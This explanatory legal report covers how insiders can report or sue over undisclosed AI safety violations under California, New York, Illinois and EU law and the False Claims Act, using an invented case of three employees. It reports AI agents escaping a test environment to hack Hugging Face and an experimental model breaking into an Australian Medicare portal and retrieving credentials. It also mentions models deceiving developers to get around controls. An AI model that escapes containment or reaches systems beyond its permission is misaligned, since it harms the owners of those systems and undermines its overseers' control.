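# Who may sue over undisclosed AI safety violations, and how insiders can report them

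## What counts as an AI safety violation, and the ways an insider can act on one

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They do most of this testing on their own machines and keep many of the results private. Some newer statutes require them to publish some of their findings and report certain incidents, and older laws against fraud and deception apply to anything they choose to say publicly. When a developer breaks one of these rules, often only its staff know. Their options depend on the kind of violation and on whether they want to inform an authority or go to court themselves. The United States has the most developed system of private lawsuits on the government's behalf, while the European Union relies mainly on regulators and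 on legal protection for people who report to them.

### Four kinds of undisclosed problem

The simplest kind of violation is a breach of a statutory duty. In California, for instance, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Failing to report such an incident is itself a violation. There is no general federal duty to report. The broadcaster CNA surveyed US law in September 2026 and found only rules written for other problems: listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. Whether an unreported incident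 is a violation can therefore depend on where the developer operates, whether it has public shareholders and whose data was involved.

A developer with no duty to publish anything about its testing can still break the law by making a false public statement about it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue companies for deceptive practices, and CNA notes that this could cover inaccurate claims about safeguards. States have similar powers. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over events including a July attack in which OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that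 OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and seeks $2,500 for each violation it proves. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A federal agency that buys a model may receive the same false sentence in the developer's safety report, delivered with the contract papers. If the developer knows that the report is false, and the falsehood bears on the agency's decision to pay, the developer may also have violated the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. A falsehood that had no bearing on the purchase would probably not be enough. This is the most consequential kind of violation for an insider, because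 the Act is the main law that lets a private person sue in the government's name.

Some serious dangers break no law. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone, so long as no data has leaked and no investor or consumer has suffered. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about this. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount the signatories' complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect staff who warn of a lawful but serious threat to national security or to public health or safety, provided that the danger is "substantial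 and specific". The bill would not make the danger itself unlawful, so even if Congress passed it, an employee who knew of an alarming but legal test result could give a protected warning but would have no violation to sue over.

### Why outsiders rarely see them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that California's governor convened, concludes that the AI industry shows "systemic opacity in key areas". It lists safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the subjects the public lacks information about. A developer that skips a model test leaves traces mostly in its own computing records, whereas a factory that skips a pollution test may still leave traces in a river.

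An incident in Australia shows how long such a trace can go unseen. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to the company's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public side of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held only aggregated data, with no individual claims or medical histories, as the defence minister stressed in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

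Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in other accounts). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks later, during a review of past runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, about four weeks after that, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

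Australia's own systems had not caught the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the company's handling of it before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned it is better to inform people even with partial information. His explanation is plausible, and nothing in the tabled timeline contradicts it. Still, for those four weeks the government depended entirely on OpenAI to judge when it knew enough, and only someone inside the company could have told the government sooner.

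The dependence continued after notification. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. OpenAI's fuller statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia, according to the version IT-Online relays. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the review had progressed in the meantime. But an outsider comparing the two texts cannot tell whether the first contained an early mistake or a false statement, and the difference matters a great deal in law.

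It is also uncertain whether the delay broke any rule. At the time of the October hearing, Australia was still considering whether to require reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and whether the hack itself had breached Australian law. Even with a deadline, it can be unclear when a report is due. According to Mondaq, California's statute leaves key terms undefined, including "discover", which triggers reporting deadlines. A company could be said to discover an incident when its systems record it, or only when a person reads the record. In the Medicare case, those moments were up to eight weeks apart.

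Employees may not see much more than outsiders do. OpenAI told the inquiry's members that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. It was searching about 50 petabytes of records for others, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reported. A typical engineer at such a company would know of a violation only if it happened on their own project or if they pieced it together from scraps of information. Outsiders have no sound basis for estimating how many violations never surface. The count of more than 80 incidents in California's complaint comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and Bonta wrote that the true extent of the company's violations is unknown.

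### Tips, protection, rewards and lawsuits

An employee who learns of a violation can send a tip to an authority, which then decides whether to act. A tip requires the least proof, and even partial information may help investigators who already have other evidence. When California sued OpenAI, Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch, saying the company had not answered its detailed questions, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has gone further by inviting workers across the industry to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes. The drawback of a tip is that the authority may set it aside, and the employee usually cannot force the authority to act.

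Protection from retaliation covers what an employer does to an employee after a report. Someone who loses a job for reporting a skipped test may bring a retaliation claim and win reinstatement or back pay, but the claim does not correct the false safety report. In the United States this protection is patchy. Sayidali and colleagues note that no single federal whistleblower law exists, that the federal rules for private-sector workers mostly cover specific forms of wrongdoing, and that most states, New York excepted, protect only reports of legal violations. The current federal AI bills would protect workers who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were mistaken. Even so, an employer's motive is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave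 an unrelated reason, which she denies.

A reward is a payment for information that leads to successful enforcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known American programme. The informant provides evidence, the Commission brings the case, and the informant receives a share of the money it collects. An employee who wants a reward therefore depends on the authority both to take up the case and to win it. If the legislature has not set up a reward programme for the law in question, even a decisive tip may earn nothing.

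An employee who sues on the government's behalf becomes a party to the case. In such a suit, called qui tam, a private person (the relator) files in the government's name and keeps a share of any money recovered, although the government may take over the case. This option gives an insider the most influence but also requires the strongest evidence, because a court will examine the complaint before anyone has searched the developer's files. An employee can combine these steps, for example by adding a personal retaliation claim if fired after filing a qui tam suit.

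### Standing

An employee needs a special law to sue over the violation itself because of the doctrine of standing, which determines who may bring a particular claim before a court. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury, trace it to the defendant's conduct, and show that a court order would probably remedy it. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), where it denied standing to conservationists who hoped to see endangered animals abroad some day but had no definite plans to travel.

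*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a later decision, is closer to the case of a skipped safety test. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages for the inaccurate files because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. It did not let the other 6,332 do so, because the bureau had not sent out their reports. When a developer releases a model without the promised test, most people are in the same position as those 6,332. The developer may have broken a rule and created a real risk, but no member of the public can point to an injury until the model harms someone.

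State law can raise similar barriers. California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. The Attorney General can bring both claims without showing a personal injury, but a private person would need to have lost money or property to bring the first, and to have suffered an injury different in kind from everyone else's to bring the second. Some private parties could meet these tests, such as a company whose servers an AI agent broke into, an investor who lost money on false assurances, or perhaps a customer who paid for a model because of its safety report. But they would first have to find out what happened, and the employee who knows has usually lost nothing. One can reasonably defend these limits on the grounds that standing rules keep courts from becoming a forum for general complaints about company conduct and leave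 enforcement to officials who answer to voters. A qui tam law makes an exception by letting the employee sue over the government's loss.

### An invented case: employees A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer publishes a report saying that it completed a test of a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, although nobody ran the test. The developer gives the same report to a federal agency, which buys the model.

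Employee A attended the meeting where managers cancelled the test. Employee B looks after the company's computing logs and has copies that show a gap in the weeks when the test should have run. Employee C works on another team and saw neither the meeting nor the logs. But C knows that the test needs about six weeks of computing time and that the company released the model four weeks after training ended, so C concludes that the test cannot have taken place.

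The false sentence in the report is both a false public statement about testing and a false statement to a government customer. It may also breach a statutory duty if a law on safety reports covers the developer. All three employees could send a tip today, and any of them could bring a retaliation claim if the company punished them for a report that the law protects. A suit under the False Claims Act is possible only because the company sold the model to the agency.

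A has direct knowledge of the cancellation from being in the room. B has partial evidence, because the gap could mean that the test never ran, that it ran on a contractor's machines, or that the logging failed. C has inferential evidence, which rests on assumptions that may be wrong. The company might have doubled the hardware and finished in three weeks, or tested a nearly complete version of the model before training ended. Even A's account is incomplete, because managers could have reversed their decision after the meeting. Unless one of the three also worked on the sale, none of them can say who sent the report to the agency, or whether that person knew the sentence about the test was false.

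## Who may sue under the AI safety laws now in force

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law on severe risks from advanced AI. None of these laws would let employee A, B or C sue over the skipped test, because they leave penalties to public authorities. California's law and the EU's already apply, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois is phasing its law in. An employee who wants to sue over the violation itself has to use older California statutes on labour, business practices and charities, each of which allows private claims only under narrow conditions.

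### California's SB 53

SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under that framework, with their results. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

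These rules fit the skipped test better than the duty to report incidents does. A "critical safety incident" is mostly an event that has already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A developer that skips a test therefore probably has no incident to report. But if the developer promised the test in its framework, it may have violated the framework, made a false statement and published a defective summary.

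Only the Attorney General may sue to recover the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to the legislative analysis. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so a court could treat a skipped test and a false statement about it as one violation or as several. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

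SB 53's penalty clause also has a gap, because it applies only to large developers. The law prohibits smaller companies that train frontier models from misleading the public about catastrophic risk too, but sets no civil penalty if they do. The Attorney General would have to rely on another law.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) concludes that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance with the Act (SB 53), although employees can sue over retaliation. This is almost certainly right, because the California Supreme Court required a clear sign that the legislature meant to create a private claim in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), and SB 53 has no such sign outside its employee provisions. Still, SB 53 does not expressly rule out private suits, and it preserves rights and remedies under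 existing law, which leaves some room for the indirect routes.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in 2025, but the legislature rewrote it before it took effect. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) closely follows California's, including the rule against false statements, but requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. That wording leaves less room for delay than California's undefined "discovering". A company that wanted to learn more first, as OpenAI said it did in the Medicare case, could miss the deadline while still investigating.

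Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were ten times higher, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. However, the basic statement covers ownership and contact details, so a lie about testing would not normally appear there. The Act specifies that it creates no private right of action.

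The Illinois law, SB 315, has the same $1 million and $3 million penalty limits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* lets only the Attorney General sue for these penalties and creates no private right of action. The law adds a required annual audit by an outside party, which the Daily Herald reports is the first such requirement in the country. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Senate-passed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028. It bars financial ties between auditor and developer, gives the auditor access to unredacted material, and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor who asked for the results of the skipped test would probably notice that there were none, though perhaps long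 after the model's release.

The three states also differ in who first learns of an incident. Illinois developers must report to the Attorney General as well as to the state's emergency agency. California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York developers report to the office within Financial Services. Both offices may pass reports on, but neither has to send every report to the Attorney General, so the official who can sue may not know about an incident. A private claimant could not get incident reports through a public records request either, because all three laws exempt them from disclosure.

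### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the model's provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed a Code of Practice that sets out the details. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that companies outside the Code, such as Meta, must show compliance by other adequate means. The Code requires incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release.

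Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than any single penalty under the American laws.

Only the Commission can impose these fines, but the Act lets several others prompt it to investigate. Under Article 89, a company that builds its own product on the model may lodge a reasoned complaint about an infringement, and under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may send the Commission an alert. Article 85 lets any person complain to a national market surveillance authority, but those authorities mainly supervise AI products, while the Commission supervises the general-purpose models behind them. Employees can write to the Commission's AI Office through its online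 whistleblower tool. A complainant receives no share of a fine and cannot take over the case if the Commission declines it.

Consumer organisations may have a stronger right. Article 110 of the AI Act adds it to the list of laws that approved organisations can enforce in court under the EU's Representative Actions Directive. An organisation that seeks only an injunction does not have to show that any consumer lost money, so it avoids the obstacle of standing in American federal courts. It must still show that the infringement harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. It seems unclear whether an untested model that might help someone build a weapon meets that condition, because most of the people at risk would not be its customers. An employee could not bring such an action but might supply the evidence for one.

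| Law | Highest penalty | Who may seek or impose it | Private action over a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | None created, none expressly excluded |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General; Financial Services for filing failures | Act creates none |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General; emergency agency for filing failures | Act creates none |
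| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | European Commission | Complaints; perhaps injunctions sought by consumer organisations |

### Enforcement so far

The public record is thin. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. In February 2026 the law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge its effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That month Attorney General Bonta told Reuters that his office was building an AI oversight programme. The office had also told OpenAI that it was still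 watching the safety of the company's products, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed examination of the law, appeared on 10 November 2026, six days before Bonta sued OpenAI. The study, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. The study's summary focuses on choices California still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It concludes that the state must become better able to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

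This account is more optimistic about verification than that of Americans for Responsible Innovation, but the statute supports the critics' view. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, but does not empower the office to inspect developers or repeat their tests. The Attorney General can use general powers to demand documents, but needs a reason first.

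Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows that much of the enforcement can rely on older law. He seeks $2,500 for each violation, the penalty in California's Unfair Competition Law, which long predates SB 53. That is much less than $1 million, but a court may count many more violations if a company repeats a misleading statement to many people. The first official figures under SB 53 are due from 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General must begin publishing annual, anonymised information about employee reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. In Europe, the Commission has been able to impose fines for only a few months, and a contested case would normally take much longer.

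California added two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 813*, defines an independent verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. As these sources describe them, neither law gives private parties a right to sue or changes who may recover SB 53's penalties. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 included a channel for reporting misconduct by auditors. If that channel is in the final law, it would help someone who knew of a dishonest audit, but not someone like A, whose complaint is about the developer. The audits could still help insiders, because each one creates a dated record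 of what the developer claimed to have tested, which an employee could later compare with what happened.

### Labour penalties as an indirect route

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) looks like the most promising indirect route, because it lets employees sue on the state's behalf. The legislature passed it in 2003 after concluding that the labour agencies had too few staff to enforce the Labor Code. An employee first notifies the state's labour agency and the employer. If the agency does not take up the matter, usually within 65 days, the employee may sue for the civil penalties the state could have collected. Since a 2024 reform, the state keeps 65% of the penalties and the affected employees share 35%. The California Supreme Court called a PAGA suit a type of qui tam action in *Iskanian v. CLS Transportation* (2014).

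PAGA covers only Labor Code violations. SB 53's employee provisions are in the Labor Code, but its safety duties are in the Business and Professions Code, so an employee cannot use PAGA to collect a penalty for a skipped test or a false safety report. This conclusion rests on the text of the two statutes, because no published court decision appears to have applied PAGA to SB 53.

The employee provisions are a better fit. They forbid a developer to stop "covered" employees, those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, from reporting certain dangers and violations, or to retaliate against them. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for breaking these provisions. When a Labor Code rule has no civil penalty, PAGA supplies a default, generally $100 per affected employee per pay period. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and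 compliance requirements* (2025) states that relief under the whistleblower provisions is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. If correct, that would exclude PAGA penalties. But the statute makes its remedies cumulative with those under all other state laws, which suggests that the default penalty is available. A court could still adopt the narrower reading, perhaps because the legislature specified remedies for these provisions without mentioning penalties.

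Even on the broader reading, PAGA excludes most claims over notices that an employer failed to post or send, so it probably would not cover a developer's failure to tell staff about their rights. A contract that barred staff from going to the Attorney General would be a stronger basis for a suit. If the contract bound 40 covered employees for a year with 26 pay periods, the default penalty would be $104,000 before any reductions, and the employees would share $36,400 of that. The sum is trivial for a large developer, but the suit might also get rid of the contract.

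The 2024 reform narrowed this route. Previously, an employee who had suffered one Labor Code violation could also seek penalties for different violations against colleagues, as a state appeals court held in *Huff v. Securitas Security Services* (2018). Now the employee must have "personally suffered" each violation alleged, normally within the past year. Someone bound by an unlawful secrecy contract could still seek penalties for violations against colleagues bound by the same contract, but someone who had only learned that the company punished a colleague for a report could not sue over that punishment. The rule makes sense for wage disputes, because most workers can see their own payslips, but in AI safety cases it excludes well-informed witnesses who have not suffered a violation themselves.

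### Lost money or property

The Unfair Competition Law covers the false safety report more directly. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claimant can often show that a practice was unlawful by showing that it violated another statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base such a claim on a federal banking disclosure law, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that law. By analogy, a private claimant might rely on SB 53's ban on false statements. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's own penalty, but this would not necessarily bar the claim, since a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law can obtain an injunction and the return of money but no civil penalty. No court seems to have decided whether a private claimant can use SB 53 this way.

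The difficulty is that a plaintiff must have lost money or property, a requirement voters added through Proposition 64 in 2004. The unlawful practice must have caused the loss, but the amount can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people who had bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." could sue because they would not have bought them without the label. A business could make a similar argument if it paid for an AI model because the developer falsely reported completing a safety test. An employee who drew a normal salary while the company published the false report could not, because they would have lost no money. An employee fired for objecting would have lost money, but because of retaliation rather than the report, so an employment claim would fit better.

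The Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers sue without having suffered a loss themselves. SB 53 bars new local rules on catastrophic AI risk, but it does not clearly stop local prosecutors from enforcing state law. An insider whose tip gets no response from the Attorney General may therefore be able to take it to a local office, though that office may lack the technical staff for such a case.

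### Permission to sue over a charity

A private person may also ask California's Attorney General for relator status, which is permission to sue on the public's behalf in a charity case. Normally only the Attorney General and certain insiders, such as directors, may sue when someone misuses a charity's assets. The relator usually pays for the case, and the Attorney General can supervise it or withdraw permission. A successful suit restores assets to the charity or enforces duties owed to it. The relator earns no statutory share, unlike a relator under the False Claims Act.

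This matters for AI because a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. In October 2025 Bonta's office agreed to the company's restructuring on terms that included safety commitments. A false safety report might therefore be evidence that the people running the charity had neglected its purpose. The link is indirect, because a court would ask whether they had breached their duties to the charity, not only whether the report was false.

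OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk tried to get California to join his suit against the company's restructuring. In 2025 the Attorney General's office declined, writing that it did not see how the suit served the public interest. It is unclear from public accounts whether Musk also formally applied for relator status, and the office appears never to have granted that status to anyone against OpenAI. An ordinary employee might be a more sympathetic applicant than a competitor with billions of dollars at stake. But an Attorney General who finds the employee's evidence convincing can bring the case directly, as Bonta did in November 2026 on other grounds.

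### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

Federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, could remove some of these options. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order does not repeal SB 53, because a president cannot cancel a state statute. That would take an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

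Congress appears not to have passed such an act. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a widening split at the end of September 2026, when Governor Newsom was deciding on new AI bills while leading AI executives met Trump to endorse industry self-regulation. The state laws remain in force for now, but the federal government may still challenge them or persuade Congress to act.

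Even if no one challenges SB 53, it does not apply where federal law preempts it, or to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if a defence agency's contract forbade a company to publish details of a test, the company could cite that clause to explain a gap in its public report. But the clause would not obviously excuse a false claim that the test took place.

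### What A, B and C could do

Suppose the developer in the invented case is large and based in California, its framework promised the test, and it also offers the model in Europe. A could give California's Attorney General the most useful tip. SB 53 excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith, but A can testify that managers knew on the day of the meeting that they had cancelled the test. The state would still need evidence of what happened afterwards, which B's logs could help supply. The Attorney General could also demand records from the company and its contractors to find out whether the test ran elsewhere.

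The four weeks between training and release amount to about 20 business days, the minimum that the EU Code recommends for evaluators' access. The schedule alone therefore does not show a breach of that recommendation, which weakens C's timing argument under these laws. The Commission or the Attorney General might still be justified in asking how a six-week test fitted into four weeks, and the company could answer quickly if it had the results.

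A, B and C could not sue for SB 53's penalty. A could try a PAGA suit over a contract forbidding reports to the Attorney General if the company had made A sign one and A's job included managing the risk of critical safety incidents. B, who maintains computing logs, would probably fall outside the definition of a covered employee, and C might too. None of them lost money through the false report, so they cannot sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though a business customer who relied on the report might sue and call them as witnesses. They could become relators only if a charity controlled the developer and the Attorney General gave permission. They would have to rely on the developer's sale of the model to the federal agency to sue over the false report without first obtaining an official's consent or showing a loss of their own.

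## How a private person sues for the government under the False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods during the Civil War. In 1986, Congress increased the incentives for private relators to sue, and their suits now account for most of what the government recovers under the Act. A, B and C could sue under the Act without having lost anything themselves, but only over falsehoods connected to federal money.

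### From complaint to payment

Under the U.S. Code, a relator files a complaint in the government's name and gives the Justice Department a copy, along with a written disclosure of substantially all the material evidence and information the relator has. A's disclosure would describe the meeting, who attended and the reasons the managers gave. It should probably also include information that helps the company, such as a rumour that a contractor ran the test later.

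The complaint stays under seal, hidden from the developer and the public, for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. The department's 60 days begin only when it has both the complaint and the evidence. It can ask the court for more time if it shows good cause. The statute does not limit the number of extensions, and complex cases often stay sealed for more than a year.

A developer may replace a model several times in that period. Fina and Suzor (2025) warn in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* that by the time of litigation a model may no longer exist in the form the government bought. A relator would then depend on records from the time of the sale, such as B's logs. The seal also makes a qui tam suit a poor way to warn the public. If the skipped test left a dangerous model in use, federal officials would learn of the allegation immediately,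 but the developer's other customers might hear nothing for a year or more.

Before the seal period ends, the government must decide whether to intervene, which means taking over the suit. If it does, the relator remains a party with a smaller role. The court can limit how many witnesses the relator calls, and the government can settle over the relator's objection if a judge finds the terms fair. If the government declines, the relator may continue alone. The government can still ask for copies of the court papers, join later for good cause, or seek to end the suit, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (Willett, 2026).

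A successful relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government intervened, depending on how much the relator contributed, and 25 to 30 percent if it declined. The developer also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. If the government recovers the money through another proceeding, such as an administrative penalty case, the relator keeps the same rights. A relator who continues alone and loses may have to pay the developer's legal fees, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous or the relator brought it mainly to harass.

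A court may reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the violation, and a relator convicted of a crime for their role in it receives nothing. An engineer who typed the false sentence on a manager's orders would probably keep a full share because someone else planned the violation, but the manager who cancelled the test and ordered the sentence might receive less.

### What the suits bring in

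The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* lists $6.89 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, including $5.34 billion from qui tam suits. The department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* describes the total as the highest in a single year. More than $5.7 billion of it involved health care, so these totals are a poor guide to technology contracts. Recoveries involving the Department of Defense, which buys advanced AI, may be a better one.

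| Fiscal year 2025 | All agencies | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|
| All settlements and judgments | $6,888 million | $634 million |
| From qui tam suits | $5,340 million | $534 million |
| From qui tam suits the government declined | $2,288 million | $8 million |
| Awards to relators | $330 million | $24 million |

Relators' awards came to about 6 percent of the qui tam total, well below the 15 percent minimum. This is probably mainly because the department counts a judgment when a court enters it, but relators receive their share only when the government collects the money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, which is on appeal. A settlement can also cover claims that the relator did not bring.

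Suits that the government declined to join produced 43 percent of the money recovered in qui tam suits in 2025, but only 13 percent since 1986. In defence cases, they produced less than 2 percent in 2025. The government presumably joins the strongest cases, so these figures don't prove that its involvement helps a suit succeed. But a decision to decline is still bad news for an insider at an AI company, even though it raises the relator's percentage of any recovery.

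### When several employees each know something

Once someone has filed a qui tam suit, only the government may join it or bring a related suit based on the same facts. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Qui Tam* that this first-to-file rule blocks "copycat or piggyback" suits. The rule gives insiders a reason to come forward quickly and protects a defendant from several relators suing over one fraud.

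The rule works less well when each employee has only part of the evidence. C, who inferred the violation from the release schedule, has nothing more to collect and could file first. A could not then sue over the same skipped test, even though A was at the meeting where managers cancelled it. Because C's complaint is under seal, A might spend months preparing a suit without knowing that C had already blocked it.

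A might get another chance if C's suit fails. In *Kellogg Brown & Root v. Carter* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the bar on later suits lasts only while the earlier suit is pending. Appeals courts disagree about whether a complaint with too little detail blocks later ones. The Sixth Circuit held in *Walburn v. Lockheed Martin* (2005) that it does not, while the D.C. Circuit held in *United States ex rel. Batiste v. SLM* (2011) that it can if it gives the government enough information to start investigating. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, C's suit could block A's for as long as it is pending, even if it rests on inference.

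The safest course for A, B and C is to file together and agree in advance how to divide the relators' share. One complaint could combine A's account of the meeting with B's logs and C's calculation. They would first have to find each other, which may be difficult in a company where people are afraid to discuss the subject. An employee who comes forward too late can still give evidence to the government, but has no right to a share of the award.

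A Department of Justice primer (2011) lists another bar, on suits over conduct that is already the subject of a civil penalty case to which the federal government is a party. California's suit against OpenAI would not trigger this bar because it is a state case, but publicity about it might cause other problems for a relator.

### When a safety violation becomes a false claim

An ordinary false claim requires a request for government money, a falsehood, knowledge of the falsehood, and materiality, meaning the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay.

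Under the U.S. Code, a request for money can be an invoice to a federal agency or a bill to a contractor or grant recipient that is spending federal money for a government purpose. A developer can therefore be liable even if the agency bought the model through a cloud company. The Act excludes claims under the tax code, so a false statement made to obtain a research tax credit would not count.

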